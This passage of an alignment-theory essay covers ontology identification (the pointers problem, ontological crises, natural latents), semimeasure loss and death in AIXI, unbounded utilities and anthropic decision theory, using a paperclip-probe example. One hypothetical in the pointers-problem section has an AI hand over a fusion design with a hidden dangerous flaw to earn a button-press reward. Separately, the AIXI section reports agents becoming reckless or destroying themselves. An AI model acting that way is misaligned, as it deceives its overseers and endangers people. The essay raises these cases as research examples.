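Arbital's more hopeful suggestion is to use a language of causes, which can describe any computable pattern of observations but always marks what causes what. The engineer could show the agent labelled pictures and define diamonds as whatever causes the pictures of diamonds. This could fail if the best causal model turned out to be a simulation of some other, unreadable program. Pictures also have several causes, including the camera. The article recommends that the agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities,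 but the agent must then identify its programmers in the model, which raises the original problem.

A commenter on the article considers the problem an artefact of the example, because diamond is so easy to define that we are tempted to write the definition by hand, which nobody would do with a more realistic goal. On this view, an agent that had learned the meaning of "programmer" from its perceptions could relearn it the same way after its model of physics changed. This is a good reply for diamonds that the agent can observe directly or through their effects. But it gives the agent no basis for choosing between the full program and the trimmed one, because the agent's perceptions are the same under both.

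### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a similar difficulty for an AI that tries to serve a person's values. He represents the person as an expected utility maximiser whose world model is a network of variables X linked by cause and effect. The person picks the action *a* that maximises

E[u(X) | do(*a*)]

where do(*a*) means that the person sets the action, rather than learning about it and drawing conclusions. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are among the many latent variables. The person also cares about their true values, wanting other people to be happy and not just to look happy.

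To help, an AI must therefore find something in its own model, or in the world, that corresponds to each latent variable in the person's model. Wentworth gives three ways this can fail.

- The variable may match nothing. Somebody may want ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts.
- The person may never compute it. We can care about the happiness of strangers whom we'll never think about.
- The data may not determine it. We may hope that somebody who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.

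Wentworth has since given an example very close to the probe. We pay someone to engrave our names on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. We would be unhappy if the names weren't aboard, but if someone removed the plaque just before launch, we might never know.

The second failure needs explaining because it isn't obvious how a variable that nobody computes can affect a choice. Wentworth assumes that the person's model is *lazy*, meaning it stores instructions for working out each part of the world and runs them only when a question requires it. This lets a small brain hold a model of a very large world. The person also doesn't need to add up the value of the whole world, because a choice depends only on the parts that differ between the options.

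A lazy model also allows a better kind of identification rule. A scan of its memory finds no paperclips past the horizon, just as with the trimmed program. But a rule that made the model compute the landing site would get the answer 100, because the instructions for doing so are still there. The engineer has to know how to query the model, which is reasonable if the engineer designed it. Querying the trimmed program doesn't help, because its only instruction for the landing site is the one that deletes the probe.

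Wentworth concludes that the AI may predict the world badly if it uses the person's model, but if it uses its own, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

### Objections to the pointers problem

Several commenters found the ghosts less troubling than Wentworth did. One suggested that the AI could do whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real. Another thought that people and their AIs would only waste some effort, as people who believe in ghosts already do. Others replied that the example is too mild. Someone's entire morality might rest on pleasing ancestors they believe are still watching, and it is much less clear what a helpful AI should do after it learns that they aren't. Paperclips past the horizon are an intermediate case, because they may exist, but an AI with a trimmed model can tell us no more about them than about ghosts.

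Another commenter argued that the AI should adopt the person's prior as well as their utility function, because the person would judge the best action to be the one that maximises utility according to their own beliefs. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, its plans will be bad from the person's point of view even if it has exactly the person's values. And if the person would trust the AI's model after seeing the evidence for it, an AI that started from the person's prior would come to trust it too. The commenter meant the prior that people would endorse on reflection, since our everyday beliefs are often poor. On this view, how to match one model to another depends on what the person would want, so there is no neutral formula for doing it. Wentworth thought that a general method probably does exist, provided that it reports an error when nothing matches, though he agreed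 that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

For the probe, this proposal uses the engineer's own prior to choose between the full program and the trimmed one. That would work for an engineer who has a view, but the engineer would have to communicate that prior along with the word "paperclips".

A third objection is that an advanced AI will know what we mean by ordinary English, so we can identify a concept by naming it. Wentworth answered that the right variable may well exist inside the AI, but that we still have to know which one it is, or have some other way to direct the AI at it. Suppose an AI's training rewards it whenever a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with a dangerous flaw that the person won't notice until after pressing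 the button. A later commenter pointed out that language models already cope with requests such as "pass the butter" without any theory of reference. That counts strongly against the idea that everyday words are hard for machines to interpret. But an AI that understands "paperclip" exactly as well as people do is no better off with the trimmed program, because people have never had to decide what the word covers there. (Whether engineers can train a model to report what it represents internally is a question for a later section.)

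One reviewer of the essay suggested a formal remedy. The engineer first writes a simple, fixed model that contains the things that matter and leaves most of the probabilities open. Every hypothesis the agent considers must include a map from its states to those of the fixed model, and the map must be consistent with whatever the fixed model specifies. The agent uses the fixed model to determine the utility of a state. This lets it learn a great deal about the world while keeping the same goal.

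In the probe example, the fixed model might have one state for "probe gone, 100 paperclips" and another for "probe gone, none". The trimmed program can then appear twice among the hypotheses, once with a map to the first state and once with a map to the second. The maps supply the information missing from the code. But both versions predict the same observations, so the agent needs prior weights for the maps and can never correct them. The reviewer acknowledged that it is unclear what such an agent can be sure of learning when observations cannot distinguish its hypotheses.

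### De Blanc's procedure

The same reviewer noted that Wentworth's question closely resembles an earlier one about a single agent that changes its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal still refers to the states of its old model after it has adopted a new one. For example, an agent that should keep a region at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms, then learn a quantum theory in which atoms aren't basic objects. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* and offers a procedure for resolving it, hoping that others will find better ones.

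Both models have a finite number of hidden states. In each state the agent gets an observation with some probability, and each action moves the world from one state to another with some probability. Let T₀ˣ be the old model's table of these moves for action *x*, let A₀ be its table of observations, and let T₁ˣ and A₁ be the same tables for the new model. De Blanc looks for a translation φ, which gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. The new utility of a state *s* is then an average of the old utilities:

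U₁(s) = Σ_j φ(j | s) × U₀(j)

To find φ, the procedure also needs a translation ψ in the opposite direction. If both are good, we can predict what an action does in the new model by translating into the old model, taking the action there and translating back. The same should work the other way round, and the translated states should produce the right observations. The procedure picks the φ and ψ that minimise

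Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is 0 when they match. Here it is summed over all the states in a table. The result depends only on the models' structure, not on their states' names.

De Blanc tests this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand on the one at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that there are five squares. Most of us would say it should still go to the right-hand end, although it could aim for the fourth square, where it used to think the end was.

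A simple search program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. Its runs got stuck at several different translations, but the best of ten gave a sensible answer. The two new end squares correspond to the old ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square corresponds to the old second and third with a probability of about a half each. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and every other square gets 0. If the agent had valued the four old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

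The probe is a harder test than the corridor, where everything that matters eventually shows up in what the agent sees. The old model has four states: wire in hand, 10 paperclips on the bench, probe gone with 100 paperclips past the horizon, and probe gone with none. Launching leads to the third state with probability *p* and to the fourth with probability 1 − *p*, and nothing changes after either project. The new model is a trimmed one with a single "probe gone" state. If φ and ψ match everything else exactly, the only remaining choice is *q*, the probability that "probe gone" corresponds to the old state with 100 paperclips.

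In the old model, a probe that has made 100 paperclips stays in that state. If we translate the state into the new model and back, it remains the same only with probability *q*. A probe that has made nothing does so with probability 1 − *q*. The procedure adds a penalty for each of these mismatches under each of the agent's two actions, and another if *q* differs from *p* at the moment of launch. Apart from a constant, the total is

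−(2 + *p*) ln *q* − (3 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *q* = (2 + *p*)/5.

At *p* = 0.3 this gives *q* = 0.46, so the value of a launch rises from 30 to 46 although the agent has learned nothing about the far side of the horizon. At *p* = 0.05 it gives 0.41. Before the translation, the agent expected 5 paperclips from a launch and stayed at the bench, but now it values a launch at 41 and sends the probe. Adding eight levers that are no better than the bench before the project ends and do nothing afterwards raises the value further, to about 48.

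This happens because the procedure gives every old state equal weight, however unlikely the agent thought it was. We could fix this by weighting each state by its probability, which makes *q* equal *p* and the launch worth 30 again. But u′ also gave the launch that value, and as with u′, nobody can correct *p* later without going back to the old model.

De Blanc acknowledges that the procedure is ad hoc, covers only models with finitely many states, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also doesn't cover cases where the agent gets new sensors or the new model divides time differently. De Blanc questions the division between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about which state the world is in, and suggests that it might be better to use one model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

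### Rescuing the utility function

De Blanc's procedure looks for the closest match between two structures, whereas Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* is about what an agent should value after it learns what the things it valued are made of. In the article's example, people value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm whether or not they can feel it. They then learn from physicists that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair, believing that there is no such thing as heat, only particles that have no temperature of their own, or they might conclude that the moving particles *are* the heat and go on valuing them.

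Arbital recommends the second reaction as a default, saying that if X turns out to consist of Y, the agent should value Y as it valued X. The physics doesn't imply this advice, since an agent that dropped warmth from its values altogether would be just as consistent as one that kept it. The article instead addresses people who haven't made up their minds, and argues that it would be strange to demand that the lowest level of physics match how we happen to picture the world.

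The default works well for a paperclip on the bench. If iron turns out to be a pattern in quantum fields, the agent should count the patterns that make up paperclips.

The default is less helpful when one concept covers two things. The people in the example might have treated the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as the same thing, and they would then have to decide whether both keep their value. Similarly, an engineer who talks about paperclips that exist may have combined two properties. Everything on the bench follows from the general laws of physics and can also affect what we see. Paperclips past the horizon have only the first property. The default doesn't determine which property mattered, and the engineer may never have thought about it.

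The article also warns against rescuing a theory when we ought to rescue the value behind it. Someone who came to value caloric because they believed heat was a fluid of that name would do better to return to their liking for warmth and start again from there than to look for the most similar fluid. An agent can do this only if its engineers have kept a record of what they originally wanted, and a utility function that consists of a rule for scanning memory contains no such record.

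### Natural latents

Translation would be much easier if some concepts had to appear in every good model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when this is so. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever model he uses, so that the value of his determines the value of hers.

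The answer involves two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, X₁ gives us no further information about X₂, and vice versa.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. For example, if a machine has a switch for large or small paperclips and fills two trays at the same setting, we can tell the setting from either tray alone. Once we know the setting, the slight variations in one tray don't help us predict those in the other. The setting is therefore a natural latent for the two trays. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas, which we can measure in any sizeable portion of it.

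The main theorem assumes that Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation, meaning that it fully explains any connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her own variable is natural. Natural latents translate because any information the two trays share has to pass through Bob's variable. The switch setting is shared in this way, so it must be possible to read it off Bob's variable, however strange his model is. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, or X₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's variable must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

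The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, a coin of unknown bias is tossed in two batches of 1,000, and the side that comes up more often in each batch is recorded as its majority. The two majorities usually agree, unless the coin is almost fair. On average, knowing the second majority leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single fair toss. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

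Natural latents don't always exist. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ must always agree on some quantity that accounts for everything they have in common. The paper also requires the observables to determine the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell had previously worked with a looser, *stochastic* definition that doesn't. In one reader's illustration, the temperature of a bathroom explains both the fog on the mirror and the goose pimples on your arm, but you can't work out the exact temperature from either of them. A *deterministic* latent for the same scene would record only whether the room is cold enough for fog. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent there is also a deterministic one, to a similar degree of approximation. This would be useful because stochastic latents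 are easier to look for in data. One step of the proof turned out to be invalid, and a note in the post version of *Natural Latents* described the problem as still open. They reported a new proof in August 2026. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this proof, but the proof bears on how widely the theorem applies.

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss outcomes that nobody can ever observe, but their conditions can be applied to them. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* explains that any variable we add to a model of the observables counts as a latent, so the number of paperclips past the horizon qualifies. It isn't a *natural* latent of anything the agent sees, because it fails the redundancy condition. At *p* = 0.3, the agent has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the probe made its paperclips, and its entire interaction history doesn't change that. At *p* = 0.999, the uncertainty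 is only about 0.01 bits, so the number would pass an approximate version of the condition, but only because the agent was almost certain of it before observing anything.

Natural latents could still help with part of the identification rule. An agent can learn what paperclips have in common from thousands of visible trays. If that is a natural latent, it should carry over to any model that explains the trays. The engineer could then use it to recognise the 100 paperclips in the full program, whatever format the program stored them in. The trimmed program explains the trays just as well and would contain the same concept, but it has nothing past the horizon to apply the concept to.

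X₁ and X₂ don't have to be things that Alice and Bob can see, so we could choose two parts of the landing site. The number of paperclips there might well be a natural latent for some such pair. But the theorem also requires both agents to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and an agent with the trimmed program makes no predictions about the landing site. No observation would ever give it a reason to start making them.

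## Assigning value where a hypothesis stops or the count is infinite

The trimmed program drops the probe at the horizon but keeps predicting what the agent will see. Some other programs in a universal prior stop making predictions. For example, a program might output an agent's first thousand observations correctly and then loop forever without printing another. A utility function defined on complete histories assigns no value to a history that breaks off, so the engineer has to supply one.

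### Missing probability

The engineer can't leave these programs out, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program that has printed nothing for an hour is looping or in the middle of a long calculation. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who uses the universal prior therefore has to keep such programs.

Suppose a prior contains only three programs. One has weight 1/2 and prints 1s forever. Another has weight 1/4 and prints 0s forever. The last, also with weight 1/4, prints a single 1 and then loops. The probability that the output begins with 1 is 3/4. The probability that it begins with 11 is 1/2, and the probability that it begins with 10 is 0. That leaves 1/4 that belongs to no second symbol at all. This missing probability is the *semimeasure loss*. After a sequence x, it is

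L(x) = ν(x) − Σ_a ν(xa)

where ν(x) is the probability that the output begins with x, and the sum covers every symbol *a* that could come next. A *semimeasure* is an assignment of probabilities that may have such gaps. An agent that has seen the first 1 gives a probability of 2/3 to another 1, and the remaining 1/3 is missing.

### Death or ignorance

On one reading, the looping program describes a world in which the history ends after the first 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits this reading, and it gives the history that stops at x a probability of L(x). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly assigns the missing probability to an extra symbol outside the usual alphabet. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the loss as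 the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, because an agent that never receives its next observation can never act again.

On the other reading, the program has merely run out of predictions, and the loss represents ignorance about what comes next. The engineer could then *renormalise* by ignoring the programs that have stopped predicting and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. In the example, the agent would become certain that the next symbol is 1.

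Wyeth and Hutter themselves propose keeping every way of filling the gap. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that are admissible given what the agent knows. Here it contains every distribution that gives at least a 2/3 probability that the next symbol is 1, since the missing 1/3 could go to either symbol. Suppose the agent will get 10 paperclips if the next symbol is 1 and 4 if it is 0. The expected number of paperclips then ranges from 8 to 10 across the credal set.

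The *Choquet integral* picks out a single value. For each possible payoff, it takes the probability that the agent is guaranteed to get at least that much, then adds up these probabilities over all payoffs:

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

This is the formula for a utility *u* that is never negative. In the example, the agent is sure of at least 4 paperclips and has a guaranteed probability of 2/3 of getting the other 6, so the integral is 4 + 6 × 2/3 = 8. For the semimeasures in question, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expectation in the credal set, as it does here. An agent that maximises it therefore assumes that the missing probability goes wherever it would lower expected utility the most.

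### A press that may destroy everything

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the death reading with an environment they call "perilous". In paperclip terms, an agent runs a press with two settings. The slow setting makes 1 paperclip per step. The fast setting makes 2, but each use has a 1/2 probability of ending the history before the paperclips appear. The reward at step *t* has weight 2^−*t*, so the weights add up to 1.

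Always using the slow setting is worth 1. If the agent always uses the fast setting, the probability that the history has lasted through step *t* is also 2^−*t*. Counting nothing after termination, this policy is worth

Σ_t 2^−t × 2^−t × 2 = 2/3

so the agent uses the slow setting. If the engineer renormalises, the chance of termination disappears from the calculation. The fast setting then appears to make 2 paperclips at every step, is worth 2, and becomes the better choice.

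The Choquet integral gives a third value, which depends on which rewards the engineer lists as possible. If every step must give a reward of 1 or 2, the worst way to continue a broken-off history is with a reward of 1 forever. The fast setting is then worth 4/3, the original 2/3 plus another 2/3 from the steps after termination. If the engineer adds 0 to the list, the worst continuation earns nothing and the value falls back to 2/3. This changes the agent's choice, even though the press never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral always equals the usual value of a discounted reward stream when rewards come from a finite, non-negative list that includes 0.

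AIXI's early definitions penalised termination even more heavily. They calculated value as a limit over longer and longer lifetimes, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter observe that this amounts to conditioning on surviving forever. Rewards count only on histories that never end, so an action that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment has zero value.

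| Treatment of the missing probability | Slow setting | Fast setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count rewards only if the history never ends | 1 | 0 | Slow |
| Count 0 for every step after termination | 1 | 2/3 | Slow |
| Assume the worst, with rewards of 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Fast |
| Renormalise | 1 | 2 | Fast |

The same decision can affect whether an agent launches the sealed probe. Suppose the agent gives H1 a probability of 0.05 and the remaining 0.95 to a program that crashes when the probe leaves. If a crash counts as 0 paperclips, launching has an expected value of 5 and the agent stays at the bench. If the engineer instead renormalises over the programs that still make predictions after a launch, only H1 remains, so launching has an expected value of 100. Unlike H2, the crashing program can be refuted, since any observation after the launch would rule it out, but the agent has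 to choose before then.

### Optimal policies and computability

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for any *continuous* utility function on histories, including histories that end. Like Mennen's condition on endless plans, continuity requires utilities to converge as histories agree for longer, so it excludes the agent that waits forever. It also rules out a plain count of paperclips over an endless history, because that count has no upper limit, while every continuous utility function has one if each step allows only finitely many actions and observations.

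Their computability result favours the Choquet integral. Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, but a machine can approach each probability from below, raising its estimate whenever another program prints something. A quantity that a machine can approach this way is *lower semicomputable*. If the utility function has this property, the Choquet value of the best policy has it too. This is because the worst-case assumption gives a program's weight to the worst continuation while the program is silent, so further output can never lower the estimate.

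With negative rewards, the death reading generally loses this property. It counts a silent program as 0 from then on, so the estimate has to fall if the program later prints a negative reward. The property's advantage is limited in practice, though, because a machine that can only raise its estimates can't compute how far each one still has to rise, and so can't identify the best action with certainty.

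The death reading lets the engineer assign any utility to a history that ends, provided that continuity holds, whereas the Choquet integral always assigns it the utility of its worst continuation. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips on the bench and its history then ends. Under the death reading, the engineer can count the 10 paperclips, because they are still on the bench. If the utility function counts the paperclips left at the end, the Choquet integral counts none, because in the worst continuation somebody melts them down.

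Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death. This seems right, since a program can loop because of a quirk in its code unrelated to danger. But they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest that someone might find a principled way to renormalise instead.

### Why shifting the rewards matters

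Adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome normally doesn't change how an agent ranks its actions. The probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1, so the expected utility of every action rises by that constant. Adding a constant to every reward in a stream leaves the ranking unchanged for the same reason, as long as every stream goes on forever.

Now suppose the engineer scores the press against a quota of 3 paperclips per step. The slow setting earns −2 and the fast setting −1. Always using the slow setting is worth −2, while always using the fast setting is worth

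Σ_t 2^−t × 2^−t × (−1) = −1/3

The agent now uses the fast setting, although the press works as before. The quota lowers the value of the slow setting by the full 3 points, because its history never ends. It lowers the value of the fast setting by only 1, because the agent stops losing points when the history ends. More generally, subtracting *c* from every reward makes the slow setting worth 1 − *c* and the fast setting worth (2 − *c*)/3. The fast setting is worth more once *c* exceeds 1/2, when both rewards are still positive.

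Martin and colleagues prove that, for any agent that maximises value, semimeasure loss is equivalent to a chance of entering a permanent "death" state with a reward of 0. If rewards are never negative, for example between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome. An agent that knows the true environment therefore avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided that some other action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, for example between −1 and 0, death is the best possible outcome, and the agent dies as soon as it can.

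The 0 for death isn't in the reward function, so shifting the rewards doesn't change it. An engineer can fix this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others. The other two treatments of the press don't have this problem. With the quota and possible rewards of −2 and −1, the Choquet integral gives −5/3 for the fast setting and −2 for the slow one, while renormalising gives −1 for the fast setting. Each value is 3 lower than before, so the choices stay the same.

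Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, since an agent that became competent enough to destroy itself would do so instead of growing more powerful. They admit that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be dangerous.

For a paperclip maximiser, a value of 0 is hard to defend even before anyone shifts it. Paperclips can outlast the agent that made them, and they might still be accumulating past the horizon if the agent had launched a probe. The agent can't observe anything after its last observation, so the engineer has to judge how many paperclips the world will contain once the agent has gone.

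### Learning from survival

An agent that treats loss as death can still become reckless. Suppose AIXI considers only two environments, the perilous press and a safe press whose fast setting never ends anything, and assigns probability 0.9 to the perilous one. Always using the fast setting is worth 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so AIXI uses the slow setting. Both environments predict the same results from the slow setting, so using it never changes the 0.9.

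Suppose instead that somebody forces AIXI to use the fast setting twice, and it survives both times. Each survival halves the odds that the press is perilous, so they fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of about 0.69. The fast setting is now worth about 1.08, so AIXI keeps using it by choice, although the chance of termination at each step may still be 1/2.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, approaches zero however dangerous the environment is. This happens because survival always counts as evidence of safety, and the agent can't learn from its own death, the only event that could count as evidence of danger. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

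### Counts without a limit

A history can also go on forever and contain more paperclips than any fixed number. Suppose that under H1 the probe's output is a lottery, in which it makes 4 paperclips with probability 1/2, 16 with probability 1/4, 64 with probability 1/8, and so on. These outcomes add 2, 4, 8 and so on to the expected total, so launching has infinite expected utility. Staying at the bench does too if there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it leads to the same lottery, because somebody else might take the wire and launch it. The agent then can't use expected utility to choose between the two actions.

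De Blanc's 2009 result shows that a universal prior makes this hard to avoid. He assumes that some computable function sets a positive lower limit on the probability the agent gives each computable environment. He also assumes that utility depends on the complete sequence of perceptions and has no upper limit, and that a computer can find a finite sequence that guarantees at least any given level of utility. The expected utility of every policy is then either undefined or infinite. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, it is always undefined. A count of paperclips can't be negative, so an agent that counts them on camera would value every policy at infinity.

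The proof relies on the fact that each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight, while the largest number that programs of a given length can print grows faster than any computable function of that length. Infinitely many environments therefore have enough utility to contribute at least 1 each to the expected total. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives an earlier, simpler proof that a computable utility function always has a finite expected value if and only if it is bounded.

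Comparing two policies directly could cancel out the environments in the 2009 proof, because they give the same perceptions whatever the agent does. But the prior also contains environments that yield enormous utility only if the agent launches the probe, and others that do so only if it stays at the bench, so the sum of the differences in utility between the policies still doesn't converge.

De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends on perceptions perhaps the most questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care only about their perceptions of their family and friends. The result therefore doesn't directly cover paperclips that nobody sees, though he thinks it may extend to other kinds of utility function. It seems to extend to Mennen's. We can add to the program for H1 a short routine that prints an enormous number, then have the program place that many paperclips past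 the horizon. The new program is only slightly longer and fits every observation equally well. If the identification rule counts those paperclips, the sum diverges as before.

### Three repairs

De Blanc considers using a smaller set of hypotheses, but thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy. Discounting the future or ignoring everything after a fixed date can also keep the total finite, but only if the number of paperclips counted at each step is limited. Unlike AIXI's rewards, a paperclip count has no such limit, because a program can create any number of paperclips in one step.

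Suppose *p* is 0.3, the bench makes its 10 paperclips immediately, and under H1 the probe makes its 100 paperclips 300 steps after launch. N is the total number of paperclips. Under discounting, each paperclip counts once, with the weight of the step at which it appears.

| Utility | Bench | Launch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 10 | 30 | Launch |
| Bounded: N/(N + 100) | 0.09 | 0.15 | Launch |
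| Bounded: N/(N + 10) | 0.50 | 0.27 | Stay at the bench |
| Discounted by 0.999 per step | 10 | 22.2 | Launch |
| Discounted by 0.99 per step | 10 | 1.5 | Stay at the bench |
| Count ends after 400 steps | 10 | 30 | Launch |
| Count ends after 200 steps | 10 | 0 | Stay at the bench |

Each repair can produce either choice, and the instruction to maximise paperclips doesn't specify any of these numbers.

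**Bounding.** A bounded utility function makes each extra paperclip worth less than the one before, without penalising paperclips for being distant or hidden. Paperclips that the agent can't affect so become relevant to its choice, whereas under a plain count they add the same number to every option. With N/(N + 100), one more paperclip adds about 0.0099 if there are no others, but about 1/120 of that if 1,000 already exist. An agent that doesn't know how many paperclips lie past the horizon will therefore choose mostly by what its options achieve in worlds that have few.

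A bound also has to be fairly low to stop remote possibilities from dominating. If the utility of N paperclips is N/(N + 10⁵⁰), a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance of 10⁵⁰ paperclips is worth about 500 million times as much as the certainty of 10 paperclips.

Some people would rather change the prior by dividing each hypothesis's weight by the number of things it puts under the agent's control, which is called a *leverage penalty*. In the lottery, the possibilities would then contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The universal prior has no such penalty, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Critics of the penalty reply that ordinary evidence can convince us that present choices will affect enormous numbers of future people, and it is unclear why the same kind of evidence should not convince us when the numbers are larger.

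**Discounting.** With a discount factor of 0.99 and *p* = 0.3, the agent launches only if the paperclips will appear within 109 steps. Even if it were certain of H1, it wouldn't launch for paperclips more than 229 steps away. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) allows any non-negative weights with a finite total, and shows that if they fall faster than a geometric sequence, there is a fixed limit on how far ahead the agent needs to look. Weights of 1/*t*² fall more slowly, so the agent becomes more patient as it ages. It wouldn't launch the probe at step 100 but would from step 410 onwards.

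*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) mentions that discounting can be justified as a way to represent an unknown termination time. A discount factor of 0.99 then represents a 1% chance at each step that everything ends. This makes sense for rewards that the agent must still exist to receive. But if only the agent ends, the probe can continue without it, so the risk of the agent ending is no reason to discount the probe's paperclips. The engineer also has to decide whose clock applies to those paperclips, since they never appear at any step of the agent's own history.

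A finite horizon gives full value to a hidden paperclip made the day before the end date and none to one made the day after. Hutter notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, and that discounting has the same problem because it too has an effective horizon.

The engineer could instead let the horizon move, so that the agent always looks 200 steps ahead. Such an agent never launches a probe that needs 300 steps, however long it exists. It can also put off a simple task forever. Suppose the agent can use its wire only once, and each step it waits lets it make one more paperclip from that wire. With a fixed end date, the agent waits until the last step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it waits until it can make 99 paperclips. With a moving horizon, the best time to start is always 200 steps away, so it never makes any.

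## Counting copies and simulations

An agent can know everything about the world except its own place in it. It may have copies that see exactly what it sees, or it may have forgotten that it faced the same choice yesterday.

### A bet the agent may face twice

Philosophers study this kind of uncertainty with the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. In a paperclip version, engineers switch an agent off on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, they wake the agent only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake it on Monday, erase its memory of that day, and wake it again on Tuesday. Each time they wake the agent, they offer it the same bet, which gains 1 paperclip if the coin landed tails and loses 1.5 if it landed heads.

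The awakenings look identical, so the agent will do the same thing at each. Suppose it chooses a policy on Sunday. If its utility is the total number of paperclips, the policy of accepting is worth

½ × (−1.5) + ½ × 2 = +0.25

and it accepts. If its utility is the average number of paperclips per awakening, the two wins after tails count as 1, so accepting is worth ½ × (−1.5) + ½ × 1 = −0.25 and it refuses. The two agents agree about the coin and about everything that will happen.

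An agent that makes no plan on Sunday has to decide when it wakes, so it needs a probability that the coin landed tails. *Halfers* say 1/2, because the agent knew all along that it would wake and has learned nothing new. *Thirders* say 2/3, with 1/3 for heads, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter, since tails comes up in half of the experiments but precedes two-thirds of the awakenings.

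The choice also depends on whether the agent considers only the bet in front of it. *Causal decision theory* counts only what a choice brings about. *Evidential decision theory* also counts what the choice is evidence for, which here includes the same choice at the other awakening. For an agent that wants the highest total, accepting has these values:

| Probability of tails | Causal | Evidential |
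|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −0.25, refuse | +0.25, accept |
| 2/3 | +0.17, accept | +0.83, accept |

A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both make the choice that is best for the total. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), a causal thirder always maximises the expected total when the payoffs from separate awakenings add up, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. The paper also discusses how much we can infer from such results about what Beauty should believe. The table suggests we can't infer much, because a halfer can make up for the lower probability by counting both bets.

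An evidential thirder counts tails twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. If the loss on heads were 3 paperclips, this agent would value accepting at +0.33, although the policy of accepting loses 0.5 on average. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) presses a related complaint against evidential agents. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens.)

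### Anthropic decision theory

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) proposes a way to find the right decision without settling the probability of tails at an awakening. The method uses ordinary expected utility, the agent's utility function, the fact that its copies are identical, and the probability an outsider would give to each world, here 1/2 each for heads and tails.

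He imagines offering Beauty, at every awakening, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Before she goes to sleep, a Beauty who wants the highest total for a single cause, such as making paperclips, calculates that buying at price *x* is worth ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*, which is positive if *x* is below 2/3. For a Beauty who values the average, buying is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, which is positive only if *x* is below 1/2. The paperclip bet risks 1.5 to gain 1, so it is equivalent to buying the coupon for 60p, a price the first Beauty would accept and the second would refuse.

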